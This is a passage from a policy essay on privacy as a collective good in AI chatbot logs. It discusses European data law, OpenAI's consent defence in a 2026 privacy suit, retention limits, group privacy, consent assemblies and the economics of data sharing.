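The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied these tests to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It said developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests for training, depending on the facts. Regulators should consider whether people could reasonably expect the use, given where the data came from and their relationship with the company. A statement in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation, which is close to Solove's view. The board also recognised that collecting data indiscriminately on a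 large scale may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Regan worried about this chilling effect, and under the opinion it counts in the balancing test even if nobody can trace it to one person's data.

The opinion also says that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries. This standard protects people much better against a model repeating their details than against a model making inferences about them. A model could meet the standard and still recognise the early signs of an illness, though the GDPR would apply again once a company ran the model on an identifiable person's messages.

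On paper, Helen is better protected than most people. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone don't justify processing health information, which also requires a further justification such as explicit consent. The board's opinion does not address this requirement. In practice, a developer may not know that a chat mentions somebody's sister's diagnosis until it has already stored the chat.

European law therefore answers the objection that nobody asked each person, but it still partly treats privacy as an individual matter. When a company weighs its interests against people's privacy, the GDPR lets it count the interests of third parties, such as patients who would benefit from a better model. For the privacy side, the text mentions only the people whose data the company processes. This leaves out a minority-language speaker who appears in no dataset, even if the results expose her. Other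 parts of the GDPR are broader, since the impact assessments required for high-risk processing have to consider risks to people in general. The right to object, like any opt-out, protects the objector's own data but does very little against patterns learned from everyone else's.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would make AI training easier to justify. It would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the same balancing and to an unconditional right to object. It would also allow traces of sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to avoid collecting such data and would need disproportionate effort to remove it. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, a change that the European Data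 Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject in February 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before such proposals become law, and they often change them considerably.

The proposal would make European law rely less on consent, but it would not bring the law closer to Regan's view of privacy as a collective good. Although an unconditional right to object would be easier to use than the present one, each person would still have to exercise it separately.

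### OpenAI's consent defence

American courts still rely heavily on consent in privacy cases. In May 2026, Amargo Couture, a California resident who had asked ChatGPT about health and money, sued OpenAI over tracking code that allegedly sent users' queries to Meta and Google. In July, OpenAI asked the judge, Marilyn Huff, to dismiss the case. Couture rewrote the complaint, and OpenAI filed a second motion to dismiss on August 19.

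OpenAI's main argument was that "All of plaintiff's claims are barred because she consented", as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the filing. Its terms of use and privacy policy state that it may disclose information about users' ChatGPT activity, including their prompts, to third parties. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), OpenAI added that the plaintiff, Couture, also uses Facebook and Google, whose terms disclose their data practices. By this reasoning, she had agreed to all three companies' terms. OpenAI also said the code was ordinary website analytics and marketing technology that plaintiffs were trying to present as eavesdropping.

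If the defence succeeds, Huff won't have to decide whether sending people's health questions to an advertising company is acceptable. The case would depend on whether Couture agreed, and agreement would cover every subject. *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions. In her new complaint, Couture responds by citing OpenAI's own marketing, including a report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and said 40 million people a day consult it. She argues that OpenAI encourages people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. Under Solove's approach that would matter a great deal, because a company that invites people to confide in it shapes what they reasonably expect it to do with what they share. Huff tentatively set a hearing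 for November 2.

Other recent rulings show how much depends on the sign-up screen. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a case accusing Meta of secretly capturing "voiceprints", because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that xAI failed to move a privacy case to Texas under its terms, because Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of them. That ruling was about where to hold the case, not about privacy itself. Still, a company could respond by making its notice more prominent, which would answer the practical complaint and give the company a stronger consent defence next time.

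PPC Land reports that Couture wants to represent everyone in the United States who entered a query on ChatGPT's website. Ruth would belong to that group if she lived in the country, and OpenAI could argue that she had agreed. Helen wouldn't belong to it, even if the query that reached Meta was about her illness.

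## Minimum protections and group decisions

OpenAI's defence against Couture treats privacy as something a user can give up on a sign-up screen. If Regan is right that nobody keeps much privacy unless everyone has a minimum, some protections must apply whatever a user agrees to. In 1999 Regan recommended little more than easier choices, but these can't guarantee everyone a minimum if people can trade it away one at a time.

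### A floor that no user can waive

California's privacy act voids any contract term in which a consumer gives up her rights under the act. But one of the main rights is to opt out, which she may choose never to do, so the act guarantees a choice. A minimum protection removes one of the options. A 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data does both. A company can collect a woman's face scan if she agrees in writing, but it can't sell the scan even if she is willing, and it must destroy the scan within three years of her last contact with the company.

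The case for overriding a willing person depends on how her waiver affects other people. Job applicants who agree to a polygraph make it riskier for the next applicant to refuse. Waivers can also affect others through the courts. In the American wiretapping case that Regan quotes, a judge asked whether the person had expected privacy and whether society regarded that expectation as reasonable. Spencer (2002), in *Erosion of Privacy*, argues that people get used to each new intrusion, so a test based only on current expectations misses the cumulative effect. If most users come to accept that contractors read their chats, a judge may decide that no user, even one who objected all along, can reasonably expect otherwise. European regulators also consider reasonable expectations when they weigh a company's interests, so the same could happen in Europe.

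Both mechanisms concern what companies may do with records, and minimum protections should likewise concern what AI developers may do with them. Neither mechanism justifies forbidding people to talk about themselves.

### Limits on keeping logs

A retention limit would make a developer delete conversation logs after a fixed time, whatever the user's settings. It protects against harms that depend on having the log itself, such as theft, a court's demand, or someone matching an anonymous chat to a person's named writing. If a user has written steadily for five years, a one-year limit removes four-fifths of what a thief or litigant could get at any one time. The limit would protect much less against profiling, because the model in Zaman and Garimella's study reached most of its accuracy on country and gender with the first 5% of a person's history.

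Helen would gain more from the limit than Ruth, who can already delete her chats. Google lets users choose to have no limit, and anyone who does so also makes that choice for the people she has written about.

Users would lose old conversations that they value, though a developer could let them download a copy first. Investigators would lose evidence, which is why Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years. The loss would be greater for evaluation logs, since outsiders may want to check years later what a developer knew about a model. A limit could apply only to logs built from real conversations or mailboxes, since logs of invented tests contain almost no private details.

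The GDPR forbids companies from keeping identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires, even if the user consents. But it doesn't set a specific period, so companies decide for themselves. Google's default of 18 months is closer to a fixed limit, although users can change it. A statute limiting retention would also have to address court orders, because in 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted.

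### Bans on some inferences

A ban on certain inferences might help Ruth where deleting old logs won't, because software could still find early signs of Huntington's disease in this week's messages. Nobody can easily remove a language model's ability to detect such signs, so a workable ban would forbid companies to search for them, store the result or act on it.

European law has a few such bans, with no exception for consent. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using biometric data, such as facial images, to guess a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. However, the European Commission interprets the emotion ban in its guidelines as covering only biometric data, so an employer could still use software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of her chats.

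The American genetic discrimination law of 2008 fits Ruth's case better. It treats a relative's illness as part of a person's own genetic information, so a health insurer or a larger employer may not use Helen's diagnosis against her sister. It is one of the few laws that deal directly with an information externality. It doesn't cover life insurance.

A broad ban on inferences would also stop useful ones. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 so that it can protect them, and a patient might want a chatbot to look for warning signs in her own writing. A law could allow her request while forbidding employers and insurers to ask for the results. Congress wrote the polygraph ban in much the same way, forbidding employers to request the tests.

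### Training that hides each person

Developers can also train models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result and so lowers the risk that a model will repeat someone's details. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start. Its guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) at a time, with an ε of 2, so any one passage can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny chance of failure. A name that appears in many passages gets weaker protection.

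Google reported that VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which is a large loss of quality for a commercial chatbot. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that such training reduces a model's accuracy most for groups with little data, so people who have rare illnesses or speak less common languages would probably get the worst answers.

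No user could waive this protection in practice, because the added noise covers the whole training run. It comes closest to what Regan meant by a minimum that depends on a system's design. Microsoft strips names and phone numbers from chats before training, which is much cheaper. This would remove Helen's name from Ruth's chat but might leave "my sister" and the name of the clinic.

### Assessing effects on non-users

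Retention limits and private training would do little to protect a persecuted minority if a developer published a summary of what speakers of its language ask about. Someone has to consider the risk to the group before publication, and an impact assessment could require the developer to ask who speaks the language, who might want to find them, and whether to merge them with a larger group in the results.

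The GDPR requires a written assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. The company should consult the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to publish the result. The AI Act formally goes further by requiring public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems to identify the groups likely to be affected. This duty doesn't apply to a developer studying its own chat logs. Anthropic's rules for studies of Claude conversations protect only small groups.

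Assessments take staff time and delay research, and they may suppress findings that could have helped the minority. They also rely on the company to judge its own plans. Unless a regulator can stop a project, an assessment produces a document but doesn't guarantee any minimum protection.

### The charge of paternalism

Ruth might ask why the state should stop her from trading her chats for a better chatbot. Technology Liberation Front's *Is Privacy an Unalienable Right?* (2014) raises this objection to legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen's proposed constitutional amendment, which would prevent people from surrendering their private data even if they wanted to. The blog calls this attitude "privacy paternalism".

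Some defenders of compulsory privacy accept part of this criticism. The philosopher and lawyer Anita Allen holds that the state may sometimes impose privacy on people who would otherwise make self-defeating choices. According to a review of her book *Unpopular Privacy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this covers only "essential" kinds of privacy that gentler and more practical measures can't secure. In *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy*, Allen (2013) also asks whether people have a moral responsibility to protect their own information, besides any duty to protect other people's.

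Regan's argument doesn't depend on either claim, because a minimum protection can restrict one person for the sake of others. The Regulatory Review's *Hiding Our Unpopular Privacy* (2011) discusses law professor Ian Ayres's proposal to make anonymity mandatory for political donations. A politician who can't tell who gave money can't reward the donor. If donors could waive their anonymity, politicians would expect them to, and anyone who stayed anonymous would look like someone who hadn't given. Similarly, the secret ballot doesn't let voters get a receipt proving how they voted, because employers and husbands would ask to see it.

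This defence covers only some of the minimum protections. A retention limit protects Helen, and private training hardly restricts Ruth. But a ban that stopped Ruth from asking a chatbot about her own risk of Huntington's would restrict her for her own good, so the charge of paternalism would be fair.

The law professor Eric Posner argues in *Eric A. Posner Reviews Anita Allen's "Unpopular Privacy"* that compulsory privacy can't work, because people will tell their secrets to friends, publish them in memoirs or confess them on television. That is a good reason not to regulate what people say, but a much weaker objection to rules for a few companies' servers, which an inspector can visit.

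The economic objection is harder to answer. In *The Law and Economics of Privacy*, Gilman and Wagman (2023) see only slight evidence that broad privacy laws bring benefits, and think the costs already observed are a reason for caution about uniform rules. A lawmaker who proposed a one-year limit on chat logs couldn't show that it would make anybody speak more freely, because the evidence on self-censorship with chatbots is weak. The case for the limit has to rest mainly on the exposure of people like Helen, which is easier to demonstrate.

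Lev-Aretz and Nielsen take public health as a model because it emphasises prevention and tries to change the social norms around individual choices. A ban on smoking in bars is a good comparison, since it overrides the choice of willing smokers to protect the staff. But health officials could count lung cancer cases before they asked for the ban, and nobody has a comparable count of privacy harms.

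### Groups that know themselves and groups that don't

Minimum protections are the same for everyone, but a community may want stronger ones, or may want to share its data for a purpose it believes in. One member can't achieve either by changing their own settings. Writers on group privacy ask whether the group itself can have an interest, and perhaps a right, in how others use information about it.

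*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) starts from the observation that large-scale data analysis usually targets crowds and that the individual is often incidental. Floridi has compared the individual to a sardine that thinks the net is meant for it, when the fisherman wants the shoal. Earlier work, such as the legal scholar Edward Bloustein's in 1978, treated a group's privacy as the sum of its members' privacy interests. The editors ask whether one can move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy, that is, to privacy held by the group itself.

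Their contributors don't agree on what counts as a group. Some start from political collectives or ethnic groups, some from people who face a common threat, and others from groupings an algorithm creates. For AI logs, the most important difference is whether members know they belong to the group.

Patients' associations and tribes know who their members are. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon, for research on diabetes. The members signed consent forms that referred broadly to medical and behavioural disorders. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration to America. The migration finding contradicts the Havasupai account of their origins. No member could have it withdrawn for herself alone, so it is a public bad for those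 who think it harmful. The tribe could respond because it had a government, which barred the university's researchers from its land. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood.

The shoppers whom Target scored as probably pregnant had no council to represent them, and neither would chatbot users whose phrasing resembled that of people who later developed Huntington's. People in such groups don't know they are a group and can't find one another, and the next version of the software may sort them differently. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor who contributed a chapter to Taylor and colleagues' book, argues that they share a collective interest they can't organise to defend, and that data protection authorities should represent it. Regulators can do this only if they learn what groupings companies use, which is another argument for impact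 assessments that regulators can read.

### What groups do in the laboratory

Voluntary cooperation is a possible middle ground between individual settings and a regulator. Based on decades of laboratory experiments, Fairfield and Engel think communities can often manage public goods without heavy-handed government.

In the standard experiment, four people each get 20 units of money. Each privately decides how much to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. Every unit in the pool pays 0.4 units to each of the four. Each person ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives anything. A person who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, so the selfish choice is always to keep the money. Over repeated rounds, people usually start by giving around half and then give less.

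Fairfield and Engel emphasise several things that raise contributions:

- **Communication.** Groups that can talk before deciding give much more, even when nobody can enforce a promise.
- **Sanctions.** The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. In the last round, more than three-quarters gave at least 15 of their 20 units. Without punishment, nearly 60% gave nothing.
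- **Framing.** James Andreoni described the same payoffs either as a contribution that helps others or as a private purchase that hurts them. People gave about twice as much under the first description.

Mark Isaac and colleagues found in 1994 that groups of 40 and 100 gave at least as large a share as groups of four and ten, provided each unit given returned the same amount to the giver. That condition fails for chatbots. In the invented service with 1,000 users, a person who gives up a benefit of 5 by not sharing spares herself only 0.02 in harm. That returns 0.004 to her for each unit she gives up, a hundredth of what a laboratory player gets. The whole group gains 4 units for each one given up, compared with 1.6 in the laboratory, but few of the experiments test such a small personal return.

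People can only sanction behaviour they can see. Regan cites research by Peter Kollock and Marc Smith on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where everyone could see who was flooding a conversation and regulars shunned the offenders. ChatGPT users can't see who has left on the setting that allows their chats to be used for training. Punishment can also go wrong. In later experiments in 16 cities, players in some cities regularly punished those who were generous.

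Developers control the other conditions. They decide whether users can talk to each other about data and how to describe the choice. "Improve the model for everyone" presents sharing as a contribution to a public good, and Andreoni's result predicts that this wording will produce the most sharing. A regulator could require the description to include the people named in the chats as well. For chatbots, some government intervention seems necessary just to make cooperation possible.

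### Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a 1517 rule forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The limit is easy to check, and the villagers enforce it themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) draws eight conditions from cases like this.

Later scholars have extended the approach to resources that people don't use up. Mir's *Designing for the Privacy Commons* applies it to the design of systems that enforce privacy. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg (2021) examine three bodies whose members need to trust each other with ideas: Chatham House, the London institute whose rule lets guests repeat what they heard but not who said it; the Gordon Research Conferences, where scientists discuss unpublished work; and a technical advisory group on broadband.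 They argue that rules about information help create the trust that this sharing depends on.

An open web forum for people with Huntington's could meet most of Ostrom's conditions. The users of a large chatbot meet hardly any.

| Ostrom's condition | A patients' forum | Users of a large chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Moderators can admit and remove members | Anyone may join, and the logs include people who never did |
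| Rules that fit local conditions | Members can ban copying but welcome a trusted study | Much the same terms for very different people |
| Those affected can change the rules | Members can vote | The company rewrites the terms |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Moderators see every post, though not every crawler | Users can't see what others share or what the company does |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Warning, suspension, ban | None that users can apply |
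| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Moderators or a members' committee | Complaints to the company, or a lawsuit |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | The law protects associations | Users may organise, but the company needn't bargain |
| Smaller bodies within larger ones | Local groups within a national association | None |

The forum's members can govern one another, but they have little power over a company that crawls the site and copies their posts, because the company isn't a member and a ban wouldn't deter it.

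### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud so that it could build speech recognition software. It collected over 300 hours of recordings in ten days, probably because people trusted Te Hiku. It then refused to sell the recordings to a foreign company and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it and lets others use it only for purposes that benefit Māori.

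Four years later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model. Its training data included about 1,400 hours of Māori audio that OpenAI had collected from the internet, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had gathered. People at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the communities the language came from.

Te Hiku's approach worked for the recordings it held, which shows that a community can collect data on its own terms and still build useful AI with it. But the licence can't control the use of copies of Māori speech that were already on the open web. A patients' association would have the same problem if its members had posted elsewhere. The approach also leaves open who may speak for the language, since it doesn't belong only to the five tribes.

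### Consent assemblies

Most people whose data is in AI logs don't belong to a body like Te Hiku. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose creating one whenever a decision is needed, with members chosen by lottery. This "consent assembly" would resemble the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has held on abortion and same-sex marriage. Nobody has tried it. Kyi and colleagues worked out two fictional cases and asked an expert on citizens' assemblies whether they were realistic.

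In their AI case, a start-up that wants to train an image generator offers to pay several online platforms for images that users uploaded over the years. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but no one had image generators in mind at the time, and many of the photographs show people who never had an account. The platforms fear legal trouble, so they ask for an assembly.

The request sets out what the start-up wants to do, why, and what the effects might be. The national data protection authority runs the process. In ordinary citizens' assemblies, organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people, then hold a lottery among those who accept to choose 30 to 200 members who match the population in traits such as age and gender. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes to privacy. For the images, the authority surveys several thousand people and draws members from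 both those who had uploaded photographs and those who hadn't. It holds a second assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed them.

The start-up and the platforms then explain their plans to the members, and independent lawyers and engineers describe the risks. Members question them all, and those who know least get extra sessions. The members then deliberate in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator. An assembly can accept a proposal, accept it on conditions or reject it, and it issues a recommendation only if at least 75% agree. In the story, the assembly rejects the sale because the old consent couldn't have covered a technology that users didn't know about. If the companies want to try again, a new set of members will hear them.

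The rejection is fictional, so it isn't evidence of what a real assembly would decide. In the other invented case, members approve the use of data to improve websites but exclude advertising experiments and addictive design. Kyi and colleagues cite better evidence that ordinary people can reach agreement. In research on real assemblies, three-quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90% of members.

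For genetic data, Kyi and colleagues also suggest that a family could decide together. That would not have suited Ruth and Helen, because Ruth was asking how to tell their parents, who would have found out when asked for consent.

### Who would decide, and for whom

Helen has never used a chatbot, so privacy settings give her no say, but she could have a seat in a consent assembly. However, a random panel will often miss small groups. If 1% of a country speaks a minority language, a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. For an illness that affects one person in 10,000, the chance is 99%. Separate assemblies can solve this for groups whose members know they belong, but not for groups that exist only in a company's software, because nobody knows whom to invite.

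The 75% rule raises a different difficulty. If 60 of 100 members want to refuse and 40 want to accept, the assembly makes no recommendation, and the outcome depends on the default. Any 26 members can prevent a recommendation, even if all the others agree. This lets the research proceed if companies may go ahead unless the assembly stops them, and blocks it if they have to wait for a yes. Whoever writes the default therefore has much of the power that the assembly seems to have.

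Kyi and colleagues accept that collective decisions reduce individual autonomy, and would let people opt out. If an assembly approves sharing, opting out protects the objector's own images but barely affects the patterns a model learns from everyone else's. If the assembly rejects sharing, a person who opts out in order to share is making the kind of waiver that minimum protections exist to prevent. An opt-out therefore makes sense only for people who want more protection than the assembly chose.

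Kyi and colleagues leave open how firmly an assembly would bind companies. They suggest that businesses could be required to apply its decisions and that regulators could check compliance. But they also expect that companies and regulators will sometimes depart from a recommendation, and ask them to explain why and consider holding another assembly. As one legal route, they propose recording decisions in codes of conduct under the GDPR, which companies join voluntarily. A country could pass a law making the results binding within its borders, but the start-up could then buy its images from platforms in another country, including photographs of people who sat in the assembly.

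## Data held by a few firms

In 1999, Regan compared online privacy to a commons consisting of the internet's hardware, software and technical standards. She observed that "no one firm owns a controlling amount" of them and that the public owned much of the rest. Part of her explanation for weak privacy depends on this dispersed ownership. A company that collects less data bears costs that its many competitors avoid, so no company goes first.

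The estimates she cited put just over 100 million people online at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about twelve times as many. By some estimates, OpenAI and five other companies serve most of the American chatbot market. People can still change chatbots or run a model on their own laptops, but OpenAI alone sets the defaults for ChatGPT's logs and, unless a court or regulator steps in, decides how long to keep them and who reads them.

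### Closed logs and open text

A conversation log is a club good, since the company that holds it can keep everyone else from using it. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Jones and Tonetti examine who should own such data and suggest that data may be easier to keep from others than ideas are. An engineer who changes jobs takes ideas along, while a company can encrypt its data and monitor who uses it. The methods of machine learning are public, but each maker of self-driving cars keeps its driving records private. If logs are this easy to withhold, why is the theory of public goods needed to discuss them?

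Even when a firm controls access to its data, the harm can still affect people outside its control, just as smoke from a factory falls on the whole town even if the owner locks the gates. If civil servants stop asking chatbots how to report corruption, OpenAI can't sell individual citizens an exemption from the consequences, however well it guards its logs. This argument applies only to harms that nobody can remove for one person at a time, so it doesn't cover the exposure of Helen's diagnosis.

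When a few firms hold the data, protecting privacy requires less collective action. Cleaning a city's air usually takes restraint from thousands of polluters, but OpenAI could reduce the exposure of a billion people by deleting chats sooner, without any cooperation among them. Free riding among users matters much less when one company can protect them all.

No firm controls access to scraped text in this way. If OpenAI stopped copying an open forum for people with Huntington's disease, other developers' crawlers could still read it, and so could anyone willing to spend a few dollars on an AI agent to identify the members. Regan's 1999 account still applies here, because a developer that holds back leaves the text to its competitors.

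| | Conversation logs | Scraped text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it | The company, and anyone it or a court lets in | Anyone, until the site's owner blocks access |
| Type of good | Club good | Close to a public good |
| Who can prevent a shared harm | The company, for all its users | Everyone who copies the text, acting together |
| Most promising kind of rule | Limits on what a few companies keep and do | Limits on what anyone may do with the text, such as unmasking its authors |

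Private logs can become open text, as some did when OpenAI let search engines index shared chats. OpenAI withdrew the feature but couldn't recall copies that other people had already made.

### Who sets the terms

The dilemma Fairfield and Engel describe makes users look like motorists who won't give up their cars. In the invented service with 1,000 users, each act of sharing harmed everybody by 0.02 units, but the users didn't choose that figure. It depends on how long the company keeps the chat, who reads it and what the company lets its software infer.

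Suppose the company could reduce the harm to 0.004 by deleting chats after a month and forbidding some uses, at a cost of 2 units per user. If all 1,000 people share, each ends up 1 unit ahead instead of 15 behind. The total gain of 16,000 units far exceeds the 2,000 the company would spend. But sharing leaves each user 4.98 units better off than refusing under the harmful design and 4.996 better off under the safer one, so everyone shares in both cases. The company has little reason to pay for the change because it would get no extra data.

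The dilemma therefore explains well why users' choices put so little pressure on a company, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible. Governments dealt with car exhaust largely by setting standards for manufacturers, and most motorists kept driving. Users are still partly responsible for what they write about other people, since OpenAI would not have Helen's name if Ruth hadn't typed it.

In her 2016 reply to Fairfield and Engel, Regan called for a closer look at platforms and asked what form government action should take. The two issues are connected because a chatbot company earns money from the payoffs it sets, whereas an experimenter running a laboratory game has no stake in who wins. Evidence that players cooperate in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to chatbot users, even if those users could talk to one another.

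### Users who are not a community

Regan's 1999 paper distinguishes a commons, a space that anybody may use, from a community, whose members share values and experiences and think of themselves as members. People on the WELL, an early online conferencing system with its own customs, formed such a community. ChatGPT's users share a service but don't meet one another there, so they satisfy hardly any of Ostrom's conditions for managing a resource themselves.

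*Managing* may also be the wrong word for what happens to them. *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance* warns that outsiders who impose the rules of a commons might design them to force people to contribute personal information "without representation". ChatGPT comes fairly close to this. Its users supply material that improves a model they all use, under terms that only OpenAI can change. They can opt out of training, so "force" would be too strong, but they have no vote on what the training is for.

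This is a serious difficulty for Fairfield and Engel, who hope that communities can protect privacy without much government. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some privacy is a shared good, because shared goods often have no community behind them. The ozone layer protects billions of people who have never met. In 1987 governments agreed to protect it by restricting a group of chemicals that relatively few manufacturers made, without waiting for the people it protects to organise. Conversation logs resemble this case more than a shared village pasture, because a few firms hold the logs and the people in them are mostly strangers to one another.

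The drawback is that someone else has to represent the users. The villagers Ostrom studied knew what their pasture was for and could see when it was deteriorating. A regulator acting for a billion chatbot users would have to guess how much privacy they want, and would disappoint many of them whatever it decided.

### The case for sharing more

Jones and Tonetti argue that sharing data is beneficial because data is non-rival, a conclusion few privacy advocates would welcome. In their example, software learns to diagnose skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital trains the software only on its own patients' images, every hospital gets a worse tool than if they all used images from the whole country.

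The simple version of their model in the working paper shows how large the gain can be. A company's output is *Y* = *D*^η × *L*, where *L* is labour, *D* is data and η measures how much data matter. Its useful data are its own output multiplied by

α*x* + (1 − α)*x̃N*.

Here *x* is the share of its own data that the company may use, *x̃* is the share of other companies' data that it may use, *N* is the number of companies, and α is the weight on its own data. Suppose there are 100 companies, α is 0.5, and each company uses all of its own data. Suppose also that η is 0.06, so doubling the data raises output by about 4%.

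With no sharing between companies, the multiplier is 0.5. If each company may use a tenth of the others' data, it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5.5, and with complete sharing it reaches 50.5. Extra output also generates extra data, so output is multiplied by the ratio of the multipliers raised to the power η/(1 − η) ≈ 0.064. Sharing a tenth of the data raises output by about 17%, and sharing all of it by about 34%. On these invented figures, sharing the first tenth of the data provides half of the benefit, which suggests that fairly strict limits on sharing needn't sacrifice most of the gain.

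In Jones and Tonetti's model, unregulated companies use too much of their own customers' data, because they give privacy no weight, and sell too little of it to others, because a competitor with the data might replace them. A law that lets companies keep the data but forbids them to sell it fixes only part of this. Tonetti told the American Economic Association that such a law does "a good job of protecting consumer privacy in some sense", but at a high cost. In the simulations, the best practical arrangement gives consumers ownership of their data. *Consumers Should Own Their Data* gives the example of Tesla drivers, who could then sell their driving records to Waymo as well as Tesla, each weighing the price against the loss of privacy.

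Critics of privacy law have taken the argument further. In *The Costs of Privacy*, an essay based on a 2001 talk, Walker, a technology company lawyer who later became Google's chief legal officer, describes people who withhold their information as the free riders. A woman with an unlisted number can still look up everyone else in the telephone directory, but if nine people in ten were unlisted, the directory wouldn't be worth printing. Walker concludes that companies should be able to include people's information unless those people object, since the effort of objecting keeps people with only a mild preference for privacy from opting out.

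The argument is good but incomplete, and it applies to chatbots that learn from everybody's writing. The effort of opting out doesn't depend on how much anyone loses as a result. Turning off a training switch takes the same few seconds whether a person is withholding a rare medical history or a routine recipe request. Walker also applies the effort only to opting out. If sharing harms outsiders, the same reasoning would make sharing take some effort too.

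The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a related complaint about European law in *Does Privacy Regulation Compromise the Public Good?* (2024). It argues that the GDPR lets each person veto new uses of their data, so AI systems learn from a biased sample. That can happen. Suppose 20 of 100 people have an illness, and half of them refuse to share their records, as do a fifth of the healthy people. The remaining sample has 10 ill people and 64 healthy ones, so the illness rate appears to be 13.5% instead of 20%. Collecting more records in the same way won't correct the error. But the post overstates the veto, because European companies can often rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, and people then have to object if they don't want their data used.

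Jones and Tonetti's result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what they leave out. *Is Data Nonrivalrous?*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, objects that their conclusions hinge on how they define data and rivalry. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that companies in their model can't use data to charge some customers more or to refuse insurance to people in poor health. Consumer ownership also works well only if the person selling the data is the person affected. Ruth could sell a chat about Helen to five companies, since reading it doesn't use it up, but Helen would be worse off than if Ruth had sold it to one, because each additional reader might recognise her.

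### Unequal power as the wrong

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, builds on Regan's work but locates the wrong in two kinds of relation that data create. The vertical relation is between a person and the company that collects her data. The horizontal relation is between that person and everyone the company judges or influences using what it learned from her. Most proposed reforms address the vertical relation, by paying people for their data or giving them stronger rights over it. Neither approach helps the other people whom the company judges or influences. Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* that "I cannot consent on behalf of another," yet in practice users do so constantly.

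Viljoen agrees with other critics of consent up to this point, but argues that collecting data is wrong when it produces or deepens relations of exploitation or domination. Clearview AI, for example, used images of people's faces to develop products for the police. The usual complaint is that these people never agreed, but Viljoen objects to the unequal relation between them and the police, which their agreement wouldn't necessarily fix. By the same standard, a government might be justified in collecting some data without each person's consent if doing so made people more equal.

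Suppose a health service and an insurer each buy the same prediction of who will develop Huntington's disease. The health service uses it to open clinics in poor districts, and the insurer uses it to turn people away. Both uses reduce the privacy that everyone can count on, so Regan's account of privacy as a collective value gives much the same reason to worry about each. Viljoen's account can explain why the insurer's use is worse, because it includes a principle of equality that Regan's lacks.

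Viljoen's standard also has a gap. If the health service read everybody's chats and treated everyone fairly, people might still stop confiding in chatbots, even though there would be no inequality among them to object to. Regan's concept of public value covers that case. Someone also has to decide which relations are unjust. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to do this, but a majority can vote to watch a minority, so voting can't be the whole standard.

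### A public trust in data

In *The Public Trust in Data*, Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposes that cities and states treat their residents' personal data like assets held in trust for the public, starting with location data. American courts have long held that a state keeps certain assets, such as navigable waters and oyster beds, in this kind of trust. In 1892, for example, the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's decision to take back much of the bed of Chicago's harbour, which the state had granted to a railway company.

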